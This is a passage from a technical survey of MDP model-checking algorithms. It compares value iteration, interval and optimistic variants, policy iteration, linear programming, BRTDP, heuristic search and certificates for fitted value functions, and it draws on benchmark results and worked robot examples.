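After this preparation, the two tables always converge to the same values. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a bound on how long this takes. They sort the states into levels. Level 0 contains the goal and the dead end, and a state belongs to the next level if each of its actions has some chance of leading directly to a lower one. Let η be the smallest transition probability and I the highest level. Every policy then reaches level 0 within I steps with probability at least η^I, so the gap after n · I sweeps is at most

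(1 − η^I)^n.

For the stuck robot, η is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and I is 1, and the formula gives 27.6 million sweeps, twice as many as needed. With η = 0.1 and 20 levels, it gives about 3 × 10²², more than any computer could carry out. Most benchmark models converge far sooner than the formula suggests, but it shows why no modest number of sweeps is safe for every model.

Collapsing end components takes extra memory because it changes the model's structure. It also becomes harder when a second player tries to lower the probability. Křetínský and colleagues explain that in such games, the sets of states to merge depend on the values the solver is still computing. Their algorithm therefore groups states only temporarily, according to its current bounds.

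Expected rewards raise a separate difficulty because an expected number of steps, unlike a probability, has no fixed upper limit. The stuck robot, for instance, takes a million steps on average before anything happens. Graph algorithms can supply a safe upper starting value, but Hartmanns and Kaminski report that it is very conservative in practice, so interval iteration needs many sweeps to bring it down.

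### Finding an upper bound sooner

Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, computes an upper bound from information that ordinary iteration mostly throws away. Consider a Markov chain first. For each undecided state s, let a_s be the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, and b_s the probability of still being undecided after k steps. From a starting state with probabilities a and b, the true probability V of ever reaching the goal satisfies

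a + b · min a_s/(1 − b_s) ≤ V ≤ a + b · max a_s/(1 − b_s),

where the minimum and maximum run over all undecided states and every b_s must be below 1. The fraction a_s/(1 − b_s) is the share of successes among the runs from s that k steps have decided.

The upper bound can be proved by considering the undecided state m with the highest true value, V_m. After k steps, a run from m has reached the goal, failed, or ended up in an undecided state, whose value is at most V_m. Hence V_m ≤ a_m + b_m · V_m, which rearranges to V_m ≤ a_m/(1 − b_m). No undecided state can therefore have a value above the largest a_s/(1 − b_s) over all undecided states s.

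For the stuck robot, one step is enough. With a = p/2 and b = 1 − p, the fraction is (p/2)/p = 0.5, and both bounds equal p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. Interval iteration needed 13.8 million sweeps to get within a millionth of the same answer. The example is unusually favourable because it has only one undecided state. When the fractions differ between states, the bounds start at different values and converge as the undecided probability b shrinks. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to MDPs, where it still requires end components to be collapsed. They measured an average speed-up of about 20% on their benchmarks.

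Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. The solver first runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping test is met. It then adds a small amount to every value in the resulting lower table to form the guess, and applies the Bellman operator to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, again because of monotonicity. The lower table starts below the guess, so it can never rise above it as iteration continues, and it converges to the true values.

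Hartmanns and Kaminski work through a five-state model in which the true probability is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, value iteration stops at 0.42, and the solver tries 0.47 as an upper bound. One more update raises this bound to 0.476, so the solver rejects it, lowers the threshold to 0.008 and continues iterating. It reaches about 0.474 and tries 0.524. This time the update lowers the bound to 0.519 and raises no other state's value, which proves that the true probability lies between 0.479 and 0.519.

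The check works well on both robots. For the stuck robot, an update raises every guess below 0.5 and lowers every guess above it, so a guess near 0 from stopping too early fails the check. Finding a guess that passes is still slow for this robot. If the solver adds 10⁻⁶ to its lower values, it needs 13.1 million sweeps before the guess reaches 0.5. For the junction robot with the corridor closed, a guess of 0.900001 does not change, because the update takes the larger of 0.9 and 0.900001. No value rises, so the guess passes, although interval iteration fails on the same model.

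On some models with end components, optimistic value iteration terminates only after these are collapsed, although Hartmanns and Kaminski presented it as a method that doesn't need this step. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports several such models in a comparison of many algorithms. The method is still attractive because anyone can repeat its final check with little computation, as with the certificates discussed in a later section.

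### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration solves equations instead of sweeping repeatedly, so it doesn't need a rule for when to stop sweeping. For the stuck robot, it solves V = (1 − p)V + p/2 and gets 0.5 directly. For the junction robot with the corridor closed, it may start with the policy "always wait". The equation is then V = V, which has infinitely many solutions, so the solver must first use the graph to determine that a waiting robot never reaches the goal, and set the value to 0. Going fast is worth 0.9, so the solver switches to it and finds no further improvement. Policy iteration must end because a finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, though it can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

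This argument assumes that the solver evaluates each policy exactly. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that a small evaluation error can cause a large error in the result. In a version of their example, a robot at a depot can either take a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.1 or try a jammed door. Each attempt at the door leads to the goal with probability δ/2, to a crash with probability δ/2, and otherwise back to the depot. A robot that keeps trying the door reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

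Suppose policy iteration starts with the gamble, which is worth 0.1. Trying the door once and then gambling is worth δ/2 + (1 − δ) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4δ, which is only slightly better when δ is small. If the evaluation can be wrong by ε, it may return 0.1 + ε for the gamble. The door then looks worse whenever δ is below 2.5ε, and the algorithm stops with a policy worth 0.1 instead of 0.5. An error of one millionth is enough if δ is also one millionth. One safe fix is to compute lower and upper bounds on the value of each action and to accept an action as best only when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

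Linear programming states the whole problem as one optimisation. For maximal reachability, the solver introduces a number x_s between 0 and 1 for every state, fixes x_s = 1 at the goal, and

minimises Σ x_s subject to x_s ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′

for every other state s and every action a available there. The smallest numbers that satisfy all the constraints are the maximal probabilities. At the closed junction, *fast* requires x ≥ 0.9 and *wait* requires only x ≥ x, so the minimum is 0.9 without any collapsing. Linear programming is also the only known way to solve the undiscounted problem in polynomial time.

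Most solvers for linear programs compute with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. For the stuck robot, x = 0 violates the constraint x ≥ (1 − p)x + p/2 by only p/2, or 0.0000005. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could therefore accept 0 as the answer, which is the same mistake that value iteration makes with an absolute threshold.

Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models that exposes the weakness in every rounding solver they tried. A coin flip at the start sends the player along one of two chains of length n, a good one and a bad one. At each position the player can either flip again, which moves them one step forward or returns them to the start, or jump, which ends the game with an even chance of winning. The best policy flips everywhere except at the last position of the bad chain, where it jumps. It wins with probability 2/3, but each attempt from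 the start has only a 3/2ⁿ probability of ending the game, about three in a million for n = 20. The worst policy wins with probability 1/3.

At n = 20, ordinary value iteration in both tested model checkers returned 0.247 and 0.500 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. Policy iteration with rounded numbers was correct to within 0.01 up to n = 20. The limit was n = 18 for the commercial solver Gurobi and n = 34 for SoPlex, the best of nine linear programming solvers. Beyond their limits, nearly all of them returned about one half for both probabilities, which is the result of always jumping. A tighter tolerance helps only a little. For Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS, tightening it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ raised the limit from 12 to 28. Each extra position halves the chance of moving on, so a tolerance ten times smaller adds about three positions. Storm's exact-arithmetic engine, which computes with fractions,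 gave the right answers but took longer.

### How the algorithms compare on benchmarks

The guide tested the algorithms in Storm and in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset, on 80 verification tasks, because models designed to be difficult cannot show how often these problems occur in ordinary use. Fifty tasks came from an established benchmark collection, 18 were grid worlds, and 12 came from models that its authors had assembled for their end components. The set includes only tasks that took at least one algorithm more than 5 seconds and that at least one algorithm solved within 2 minutes. Each run had 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit.

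A result counted as wrong if its relative error exceeded 0.001, which is a lenient test for value iteration with a threshold of 10⁻⁶. Only 71 of the 80 tasks had reference results, so a wrong answer on the other nine would have gone unnoticed. The results for Storm below come from the guide's manuscript. The policy iteration in the table also splits the model into parts and solves them one after another, which raised its score from 27 to 50.

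| Algorithm | Arithmetic | Solved | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with the usual test | rounded | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | rounded | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | rounded | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming (Gurobi) | rounded | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Policy iteration | exact | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Rational search | exact | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Linear programming (SoPlex) | exact | 10 | 0 | 70 |

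Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but it gave five wrong answers in 80 without flagging them, which is a serious drawback. Interval and optimistic value iteration removed the known errors in Storm and solved slightly more tasks. Linear programming did poorly despite its better worst case. Gurobi solved more tasks with similar preparation and a warm start, which uses a few sweeps of value iteration to supply initial bounds, but Gurobi still almost always did worse than the other methods.

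Surprisingly, policy iteration solved more tasks when it solved its equations in exact arithmetic than when it used rounded arithmetic, possibly because rounding errors cause needless policy changes. Rational search, which runs value iteration with rounded numbers and then tests whether a nearby fraction is the exact answer, solved half as many tasks as exact policy iteration.

An implementation of an algorithm that has been proved correct can still give wrong answers. In mcsta, ordinary value iteration gave 7 wrong answers and optimistic value iteration gave 2, but interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration 13, although both come with a proof of correctness. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components.

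The ranking also depends on the models. A separate set of 200 tasks came from a program that monitors a running system and estimates its risk from what it has observed so far. These models contain many transitions back to the start, much like the coin-flip chains. Value iteration gave wrong results on many of them, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better than all methods based on value iteration. Storing the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. The general trends were the same on nine computers, but individual tasks could differ by 30% or more.

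The guide recommends value iteration as a sensible default, in its optimistic form where the result has to be reliable. If a single model takes too long, it recommends trying a handful of different configurations. This advice covers only models that fit into memory, and the guide leaves out partial exploration methods, which build only part of the model. *Benchmark Data for The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2024) contains the log files, programs and models, so others can repeat the experiments.

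### Rounding errors and machine-checked solvers

The proofs of the two-sided bounds above assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but processors usually compute with floating-point numbers of about 16 significant digits. Suppose a robot can crash in two ways, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the requirement is that its total crash probability be at most 0.3. The robot meets this requirement, but in the usual double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a program that compares the two numbers directly reports a violation.

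Slow models amplify rounding errors just as they amplify the stopping error. If every sweep on the stuck robot rounds the value down by a tiny amount, the value settles below 0.5 by about 1/p times that amount. This shortfall is around 10⁻¹⁰ for p = 10⁻⁶, which hardly matters, but it approaches 10⁻⁴ for p = 10⁻¹².

Modern processors can round every result in a chosen direction. An interval solver can therefore round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that rounding may widen the interval but can never exclude the true value. However, the gap between the bounds may stop shrinking. For the stuck robot with p = 10⁻¹², the bounds would stall roughly 0.0002 apart, and reaching that point would take trillions of sweeps.

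Even with directed rounding, the proofs and the code can contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues list several. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration omits a detail, and the omission causes trouble on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard collection. The mcsta code for interval iteration with expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can rule out such mistakes. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify working solvers for discounted MDPs, but these solvers were too slow to compete with ordinary tools because they compute with exact numbers.

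Kohlen and colleagues verified interval iteration for undiscounted reachability, from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code with directed rounding. They first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers. Then they replaced each real number with a floating-point number, at or below it for lower bounds and at or above it for upper bounds, and proved that every operation the algorithm uses preserves this relation, so they did not have to estimate the size of the rounding errors. Finally, they proved that, for any valid input with collapsed end components, the computed lower and upper bounds enclose the true probability in every state.

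The theorem holds after any number of sweeps, so the interval is correct even with a bad stopping rule, though it may be too wide to be useful. Kohlen and colleagues did not prove that the rounded bounds come close together, because in general they need not. In their tests on 49 benchmark tasks with one million to 100 million states and a limit of 10 million sweeps, the gap fell below 10⁻⁶ every time. On the stuck robot with p = 10⁻⁶, the same limit would stop the solver before the gap became that small, with bounds of about 0.49998 and 0.50002.

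The verified code ran about as fast as two unverified versions inside mcsta and used 20% more memory on average than one of them. It replaces only one part of the model checker. The code that reads the model, builds the state space, converts the probabilities and collapses end components remains unverified. The guide names the collapsing step as the suspected cause of many of mcsta's wrong answers. Kohlen and colleagues proved the mathematics of that step and plan to verify an efficient implementation next, building on an existing verified program that finds the end components.

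## Can search and sampling avoid building the whole model without losing the guarantee?

The solvers compared above need the whole model in memory, but users often want only the probability from the start state, and many states have little or no influence on it. A solver that works outwards from the start state can avoid building those states. If it also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability, its answer is as sound as that of interval iteration.

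### Updating only the states on a path

Asynchronous value iteration applies the Bellman operator to one state at a time instead of to all states together. It can update states in any order and still converges if it keeps returning to every state that matters, but the order affects the speed. In the junction robot's corridor, a solver that starts next to the goal and works backwards needs one pass instead of 20 sweeps. Topological value iteration exploits this by splitting the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solving each group only after the groups it leads to. Klauck and colleagues cite a version of this algorithm from each community, one from 2008 and one from 2011.

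Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP; Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) goes further and skips some states entirely. It runs trials from the start state. In each state, it takes the action that looks best under the current values, draws the next state at random from the model's probabilities, and updates the values of the states it passes through. A state gets a value only when a trial first meets it, and this initial value must not be too low. A tool can compute a state's actions and successors when it needs them from the compact description in a modelling language, so it doesn't have to build the whole model first.

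A simple example shows why a solver can safely skip states. One action leads to the goal with probability 0.6. Another leads to a dead end with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state t, which leads to a huge part of the model. Even if the goal were certain to be reached from t, the second action would succeed with probability only 0.4, so the solver never has to explore the states beyond t.

RTDP has no stopping rule. A later variant, labelled RTDP, marks states as solved once further updates would hardly change their values, and stops when the start state is solved. Model checkers gave wrong results with the same test, although their values started too low and the planner's start too high. For the robot stuck in sand, with p at one in a million, the value starts at 1 and the first update lowers it to 0.9999995. That change is smaller than a threshold of 10⁻⁶, so with that threshold the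 planner would mark the state as solved and report a probability of almost 1, when the true value is 0.5.

### Adding a second bound

Bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP) closes this gap by keeping a lower bound L and an upper bound U for every action in every state it has visited. McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon introduced it for planning in 2005, and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to undiscounted reachability in arbitrary finite MDPs. All bounds start at 0 and 1, except at the goal and at a designated dead end, whose values are known. The solver samples a path from the start state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, until it reaches the goal or the dead end. It then goes back along the path and replaces both bounds of each action by the weighted averages of its successors'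 bounds:

U(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over b of U(s′, b),

and likewise for L. It stops when the largest U and the largest L at the start state differ by less than the required precision.

At the junction, all three actions start with an upper bound of 1, so the solver picks one at random. If it picks *slow*, the path reaches the goal after 20 steps, and the backward updates raise the lower bound of every corridor position, and then of the junction, to 1. Both bounds at the start are now 1, so the solver stops. It has not explored the short cut, so even if the short cut led to a billion states, the solver would have built none of them. If the solver picks *fast* first, both of that action's bounds become 0.9 while the other actions keep an upper bound of 1, so the solver picks one of those on the next path.

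Following the highest upper bound either lowers that bound, if it is too high, or eventually raises the lower bound to meet it, if it is correct. The solver can also leave rarely visited regions unexplored. If its current policy enters such a region with probability at most 10⁻⁷, leaving the region's bounds at 0 and 1 adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the gap between the bounds at the initial state.

### Finding end components along the way

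With the corridor closed, *wait* keeps its upper bound of 1 at the junction, as it did in interval iteration without collapsing. The solver therefore chooses *wait* forever, and the path never ends. Collapsing all end components in advance would prevent this, but finding them requires building the whole model.

Brázdil and colleagues instead search for end components during exploration. When a path grows so long that it may be stuck in an end component, the solver stops it and builds a small auxiliary model from the visited states and their direct successors, treating unvisited successors as terminal states. Any end component made up only of visited states is also an end component of the full model, because the definition depends only on the component's own states and actions, and the auxiliary model includes all of their outcomes. The solver then merges the component into one state, as interval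 iteration does, keeps the bounds of the actions that lead out of it, and starts a new path.

The solver may find a larger end component later and merge again, but the model is finite, so merging eventually stops. The rest of the convergence proof concerns the states that the solver visits infinitely often and, among them, those with the largest remaining gap between the bounds. If this gap were positive, these states could not contain an end component, so from at least one of them every action could lead to a state with a smaller gap. The gap of an action is a weighted average of its successors' gaps, so it would be smaller than the largest gap, which is a contradiction. The bounds therefore meet with probability 1, and they are correct at every step before that.

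The method extends to LTL. When the solver finds an end component in the product model, it checks whether the robot can satisfy the requirement by staying inside, and if so treats the component as a goal. Sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration do not combine with this kind of search. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that sound value iteration must update all states synchronously, while optimistic value iteration has no upper bounds to guide the search until it guesses them.

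### What the revision corrected

The 2025 article revises the 2014 paper and turns BRTDP into a template. The solver may choose the states to update in any way, and need not follow paths, if it meets three conditions in the limit. It must keep returning to the start state, keep trying every action that repeatedly has the highest upper bound, and keep visiting all successors of those actions.

The most serious corrections concern the paper's second algorithm, which learns without knowing the transition probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues refute an earlier lemma that this algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy, using an example that also applies to BRTDP. A robot can either take a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 or push at a revolving door. Each push crashes the robot with a small probability p and otherwise returns it to the same place. The door never leads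 to the goal, so its true value is 0, but its upper bound after k updates is (1 − p)^k. If p and the required precision are both 0.0001, the solver stops when the door's upper bound is just below 0.5001. This is still above the gamble's 0.5, so a user who picks the action with the highest upper bound sends the robot into the door until it crashes. The reported interval, from 0.5 to just under 0.5001, is still correct. Users who want a policy should instead follow the highest *lower* bound, which guarantees at least that value.

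The old proof of the lemma also applied a bound for independent random variables to dependent ones. Brázdil and colleagues had taken the argument from earlier work on delayed Q-learning, where they found a similar mistake. The proofs in the 2014 appendix were also for slightly different algorithms from those in the main text, and the revision replaces these proofs.

### How much exploration it saves

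The 2025 article contains no experiments, so the figures come from the 2014 paper. Brázdil and colleagues implemented BRTDP in PRISM and compared it with PRISM's fastest engine, which builds the full model and runs ordinary value iteration. They tried three rules for choosing the next state on a path: drawing it at random from the model's probabilities, as RTDP does; taking the successor with the widest gap between its bounds; and taking all successors in turn. The table gives average times in seconds over 20 runs for the largest instances of each model.

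| Model | States in full model | PRISM | Random | Widest gap | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
| mer, q = 0.9999 | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.84 | 6.79 |
| mer, q = 0.0001 | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 | 4.42 |

The best rule was between 33 and 193 times as fast as PRISM on these instances. On the wireless network model, wlan, the largest instance had more than fourteen times as many states as the smallest. PRISM's time rose from 7 to 83 seconds, while BRTDP always took about half a second. Brázdil and colleagues do not list the explored states for each model, but they report that BRTDP visited on average a thousandth of the full model, and that the optimal policy could reach only hundreds of states.

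The two mer instances differ only in the probability q. At q = 0.0001, some states crucial for the bounds become hard to reach, and random sampling takes six times as long. The other two rules do not depend on how likely a successor is, and they hardly slow down. This matters for verification because the failures of interest are often rare.

Four models are a small sample, and they suit the method. PRISM also computes a value for every state, while BRTDP computes one only for the initial state. The 2025 article reports mixed results since then. PET, a tool that builds on BRTDP, was orders of magnitude faster on several families of models, but on others it had to explore practically the whole model.

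Models that require the solver to visit almost every state are easy to construct. Suppose the robot moves at random from the start to one of a million rooms, all equally likely and each with its own probability of success. An unvisited room keeps its bounds of 0 and 1, so the gap between the bounds at the start is at least the fraction of rooms the solver has not visited. Reducing that gap to 0.001 requires visiting at least 999,000 rooms.

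Safety requirements can also be difficult because proofs of safety usually need to show that no policy achieves a high probability of failure. Partial exploration is much better at showing that some policy does. Suppose a system makes 30 yes/no decisions in a row and remembers them all. If no combination leads to a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability stays at 1 until the solver has ruled out a crash in each of the 2³⁰ final states. If every combination led to a crash, exploring one path would be enough to prove that the probability is 1.

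Exploring fewer states also does not help when the bounds converge slowly. In the stuck robot example, only one state is undecided, but BRTDP must update it about 13.8 million times to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, just as interval iteration must.

### Planners against model checkers

Planners have a partial remedy for the example with 30 decisions: heuristics, which estimate a state's value from the compact description without exploring the states that follow it. If a heuristic proves that a state cannot reach the target, the solver immediately sets that state's upper bound to 0. According to Klauck and colleagues, there were no heuristics for the maximal probability itself, so planners borrowed tests from classical planning that recognise only some of the dead ends and assign the value 1 to all other states.

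Search methods also needed a way to handle end components. The framework FRET ("find, revise and eliminate traps") runs a search such as labelled RTDP to the end, then examines the graph of actions that look best under the resulting values. It removes any set of states that those actions cannot leave and runs the search again, until no such trap remains. Brázdil and colleagues object that FRET yields a bound on one side only. Another planner, I-Dual, solves a linear program for a small part of the model and treats the states at the edge of that part as goals. It then adds the edge states that the solution reaches and solves again, until the solution no longer reaches the edge. The optimistic treatment of the edge then cannot affect the answer, except through numerical errors in the linear programming solver.

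Klauck and colleagues compared these methods with model checkers using their own translators between JANI, the model checkers' language, and PPDDL, the planners' language. The planners in the comparison could not do arithmetic, so the translation into PPDDL writes out addition as a list of facts. Numbers from 0 to 3 need ten such facts, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 3 + 0 = 3, and numbers from 0 to 1,000 would need about half a million. The translation into JANI replaces PPDDL's general action schemas with their concrete instances. One such schema is "pick up one block from another", which succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise drops the block on the table. With three blocks, two schemas become 12 actions.

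To keep the models' structure intact, Klauck and colleagues left out JANI models with clocks, several initial states or components that synchronise through shared action labels. They also limited the requirements to the maximal probability of reaching a goal. They compared the model checkers PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset with two planners, an extended version of mGPT and Probabilistic Fast Downward.

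Each community's tools did better overall on its own benchmarks, though heuristic search was among the best methods on some verification models, and variants of value iteration were among the best on some planning problems. Klauck and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the benchmarks are written. Verification models often consist of several nearly independent components with the same behaviour, which decision diagrams compress extremely well. Planning problems usually lack this structure or obscure it, and merely reordering the input variables can ruin a decision diagram's performance. The translated arithmetic, in turn, hurt the planners' performance. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which tool suits which kind of input than about whether search or exhaustive iteration is the better algorithm.

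Because of these results, Klauck and colleagues built a preliminary version of heuristic search with FRET into the Modest Toolset. This work led to Modysh, a model checker by Klauck and Hermanns that generates states on demand. Modysh lets users of verification languages use the planners' search without going through PPDDL. Whether such a search gives a sound bound still depends on the stopping rule, as the stuck robot example shows for labelled RTDP.

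### Planning one decision at a time

Sampling can also eliminate the table of values. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for discounted problems, computes only the next action and needs only a simulator. For each of the k actions in the current state, it draws C possible next states. It repeats this from each sampled state, down to a depth of H steps, then averages the results back up the tree and takes the action with the best estimate. This requires roughly (kC)^H calls to the simulator. The C and H needed for a given accuracy do not depend on the number of states, so neither does the number of calls.

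The search tree grows exponentially with its depth H. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after H steps changes the value by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). Keeping this error below 0.1 takes a depth of 5 at γ = 0.5 but 688 at γ = 0.99. With three actions and ten samples per action, far fewer samples than the proof requires, the tree has about 24 million branches at depth 5 and about 10¹⁰¹⁶ at depth 688.

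No fixed lookahead depth is safe for undiscounted reachability. If a planner looks 19 steps ahead from the junction, its search doesn't reach the end of the corridor, so it takes the short cut.

Monte Carlo tree search spends its simulations more selectively. A common version chooses, at each node of the tree, the action with the highest score

average result so far + c · √(ln N / n),

where N counts the visits to the node, n counts how often the search has tried this action there, and c is a constant. The added term favours actions with few trials. This resembles BRTDP's preference for high upper bounds, but the score is a statistical estimate and can lie below the true value. An unlucky series of early simulations can therefore make the search neglect the best action for a long time. The choice becomes optimal for the chosen depth as the number of simulations grows, but that does not give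 a useful error bound for the few seconds a robot may have.

Formal methods can improve the simulations. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin add "symbolic advice", a logical description of the paths worth considering, for example those that avoid danger for the next few steps. A logic solver selects actions and paths that fit the description. They showed that the usual convergence guarantees still hold, and their program played the video game Pac-Man better than plain tree search. However, advice about the next few steps does not bound the probability of a crash later.

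### Verifying the policy that sampling finds

In 2012, Lassaigne and Peyronnet proposed using sampling to find a near-optimal policy for a large MDP, then verifying the Markov chain that results from fixing this policy. The chain is much easier to verify than the MDP. Brázdil and colleagues point out that the optimisation takes place in the discounted setting.

On the junction robot with γ = 0.99, a near-optimal policy goes fast. Simulating the resulting chain about 18,400 times is enough to estimate its probability of reaching the goal to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, and the estimate will be close to 0.9. This estimate is valid for the policy and also shows that the maximal probability is at least about 0.89, but it gives no upper bound, and the true maximum is 1. The procedure therefore finds a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.8, but fails to find one if the required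 probability is 0.95, although the slow route would meet that requirement.

The difference matters more for requirements that must hold under every policy. At γ = 0.999, the discounted optimum is the slow route, and verifying its chain gives a crash probability of 0. Another policy crashes with probability 0.1, so the requirement P≤0.05 [ F crash ] is false, but the verified chain contains no information about that policy. Sampling many policies makes finding a dangerous one more likely, but it still gives only a lower bound on the maximum crash probability, and how tight that bound is depends heavily on the model. If the designer controls all the choices and will deploy exactly the policy that was checked, the missing upper bound may not matter.

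## Can a fitted value function yield a proof?

A value function that covers every state could account for the policies that sampling never tries, if it were small enough to store. Approximate dynamic programming makes it small by replacing the table of values with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable weights. In the simplest case, the formula is a weighted sum

J(s) = w₁ · h₁(s) + … + w_m · h_m(s),

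where each h_i is a feature of the state that the user has chosen, such as 1 if machine 3 is working and 0 otherwise. A neural network is a more flexible formula that also learns its own features. A typical algorithm applies the Bellman operator at some of the states, adjusts the weights until J is close to the results, and repeats. The outcome is a greedy policy, which in every state takes the action that looks best according to J.

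For discounted problems, a classical bound limits how much this policy can lose. Suppose J is within ε of the true optimal values V* in every state. Write T for the Bellman operator, π for the greedy policy, V_π for its values, and T_π for the update that always uses π's action. Since π is greedy, TJ = T_πJ, and therefore

V* − V_π = (TV* − TJ) + (T_πJ − T_πV_π).

The first bracket is at most γε. The second is at most γ times the distance between J and V_π, which is at most ε + ‖V* − V_π‖. Solving for the loss gives

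‖V* − V_π‖ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.98. The junction robot's discounted reward always lies between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose that much and the bound gives no information.

The real loss can be almost as bad as the bound suggests. With the corridor closed, going fast is worth 0.891 and waiting forever is worth 0. If the fit overestimates the junction's value by 0.01, giving 0.901, then waiting one step appears to be worth 0.99 · 0.901 = 0.892, slightly more than going fast. The greedy robot waits, which leaves it in the same state, so it waits forever. Its probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.9 to 0. Without discounting, any overestimate of the junction's value, however small, has this effect.

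The bound also requires ε, which nobody knows because finding it requires knowing V*. The Bellman error, the largest difference in any state between J and its update TJ, is more practical. The bound still holds with the Bellman error in place of ε, but it is no less pessimistic.

### Testing the fitted function directly

Instead of estimating how far J is from the truth, one can test whether it is on the right side of it. For the maximal probability of reaching a target, take any function U that is never negative, equals 1 on the target and satisfies

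U(s) ≥ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

in every other state. Then U is an upper bound on the true probability everywhere. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test for its guesses, but the test works for any U, including one that came from a neural network. Such a function is a certificate, meaning that simple inequalities suffice to check it.

A formula can sometimes satisfy these inequalities in infinitely many states at once. Imagine a robot on an endless plain that ends in a cliff on one side, with x the number of steps between the robot and the edge. The robot can stand still or walk. Walking takes it one step further from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3, and it falls at x = 0. Suppose someone fits the formula U(x) = bˣ to simulated falls. It equals 1 at the edge, and standing still leaves it unchanged. For walking, the inequality is

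bˣ ≥ ⅔ · bˣ⁺¹ + ⅓ · bˣ⁻¹,

which simplifies to 2b² − 3b + 1 ≤ 0 and holds for every b from 0.5 to 1. A fit of b = 0.51 therefore proves that a robot starting 20 steps from the edge falls with probability at most 1.4 in a million, whatever policy it follows. The true maximum, with b = 0.5, is about 0.95 in a million. A fit of b = 0.49 is equally close to the truth, but it understates the risk and fails the test.

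The linear program for maximal reachability has this inequality as its constraints. Approximate linear programming, which de Farias and Van Roy analysed for discounted problems, keeps the constraints but replaces the table of values with the weighted sum J, so the program has m unknown weights instead of one unknown per state. Any weights that satisfy all the constraints give a valid upper bound, even if the solver stops before it finds the best ones.

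However, there is still one constraint for every state and action. For a large model, a common approach is to enforce the constraints only at a sample of states, but the solution is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Suppose that, in the 200-step corridor with the short cut closed, every state has its own unknown and only the constraint that ties position 100 to position 101 is left out. The linear program minimises the values, so it sets them to 0 at the junction and at the first 100 positions. All the remaining constraints hold, but the supposed upper bound at the junction is 0, while the robot's maximal probability of reaching the goal is 1.

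A smooth formula with few weights cannot drop so abruptly between neighbouring states, which is why fits to sampled constraints often work well in practice. With enough random samples, one can also show that the fit probably violates only a small fraction of all constraints. But in the corridor, violating one constraint out of about 200 was enough to turn 1 into 0. Li's method for fitting an upper bound under PCTL constraints draws its sample states from runs of the current policy. This makes the bound tight in states that policy often visits, but gives little information about states that only another policy would visit.

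### Why lower bounds need more

Reversing the inequality does not give a valid test for lower bounds. In the closed corridor, a function L can have the value 1 at the junction and pass the reversed test, because waiting preserves this value and L is therefore no greater than its own update. The true maximal probability is 0.9.

The test fails because the reachability probabilities are the smallest solution of the Bellman equation. A function that is at least its own Bellman update is an upper bound on that solution. But a function that is at most its own update is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on the largest solution, which is 1 at the closed junction.

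In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) repair the test by adding a second function, a ranking function r, which shows that the goal can be reached from every state where L is above 0. In each state, they consider only the actions whose expected L at the next state is at least the current L. The function r is an upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach the goal with these actions if every random outcome goes well. It is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere it must be at least 1 more than the smallest r among the possible next states. Every state with L above 0 must have a finite rank.

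With L = 1 at the junction, going fast falls short because it yields only 0.9. Only waiting preserves the value of 1, but it would require r(junction) ≥ 1 + r(junction). No finite number satisfies this, so the check rejects L. With L = 0.9, going fast yields the required value and may lead directly to the goal, so the junction gets rank 1 and the certificate is valid.

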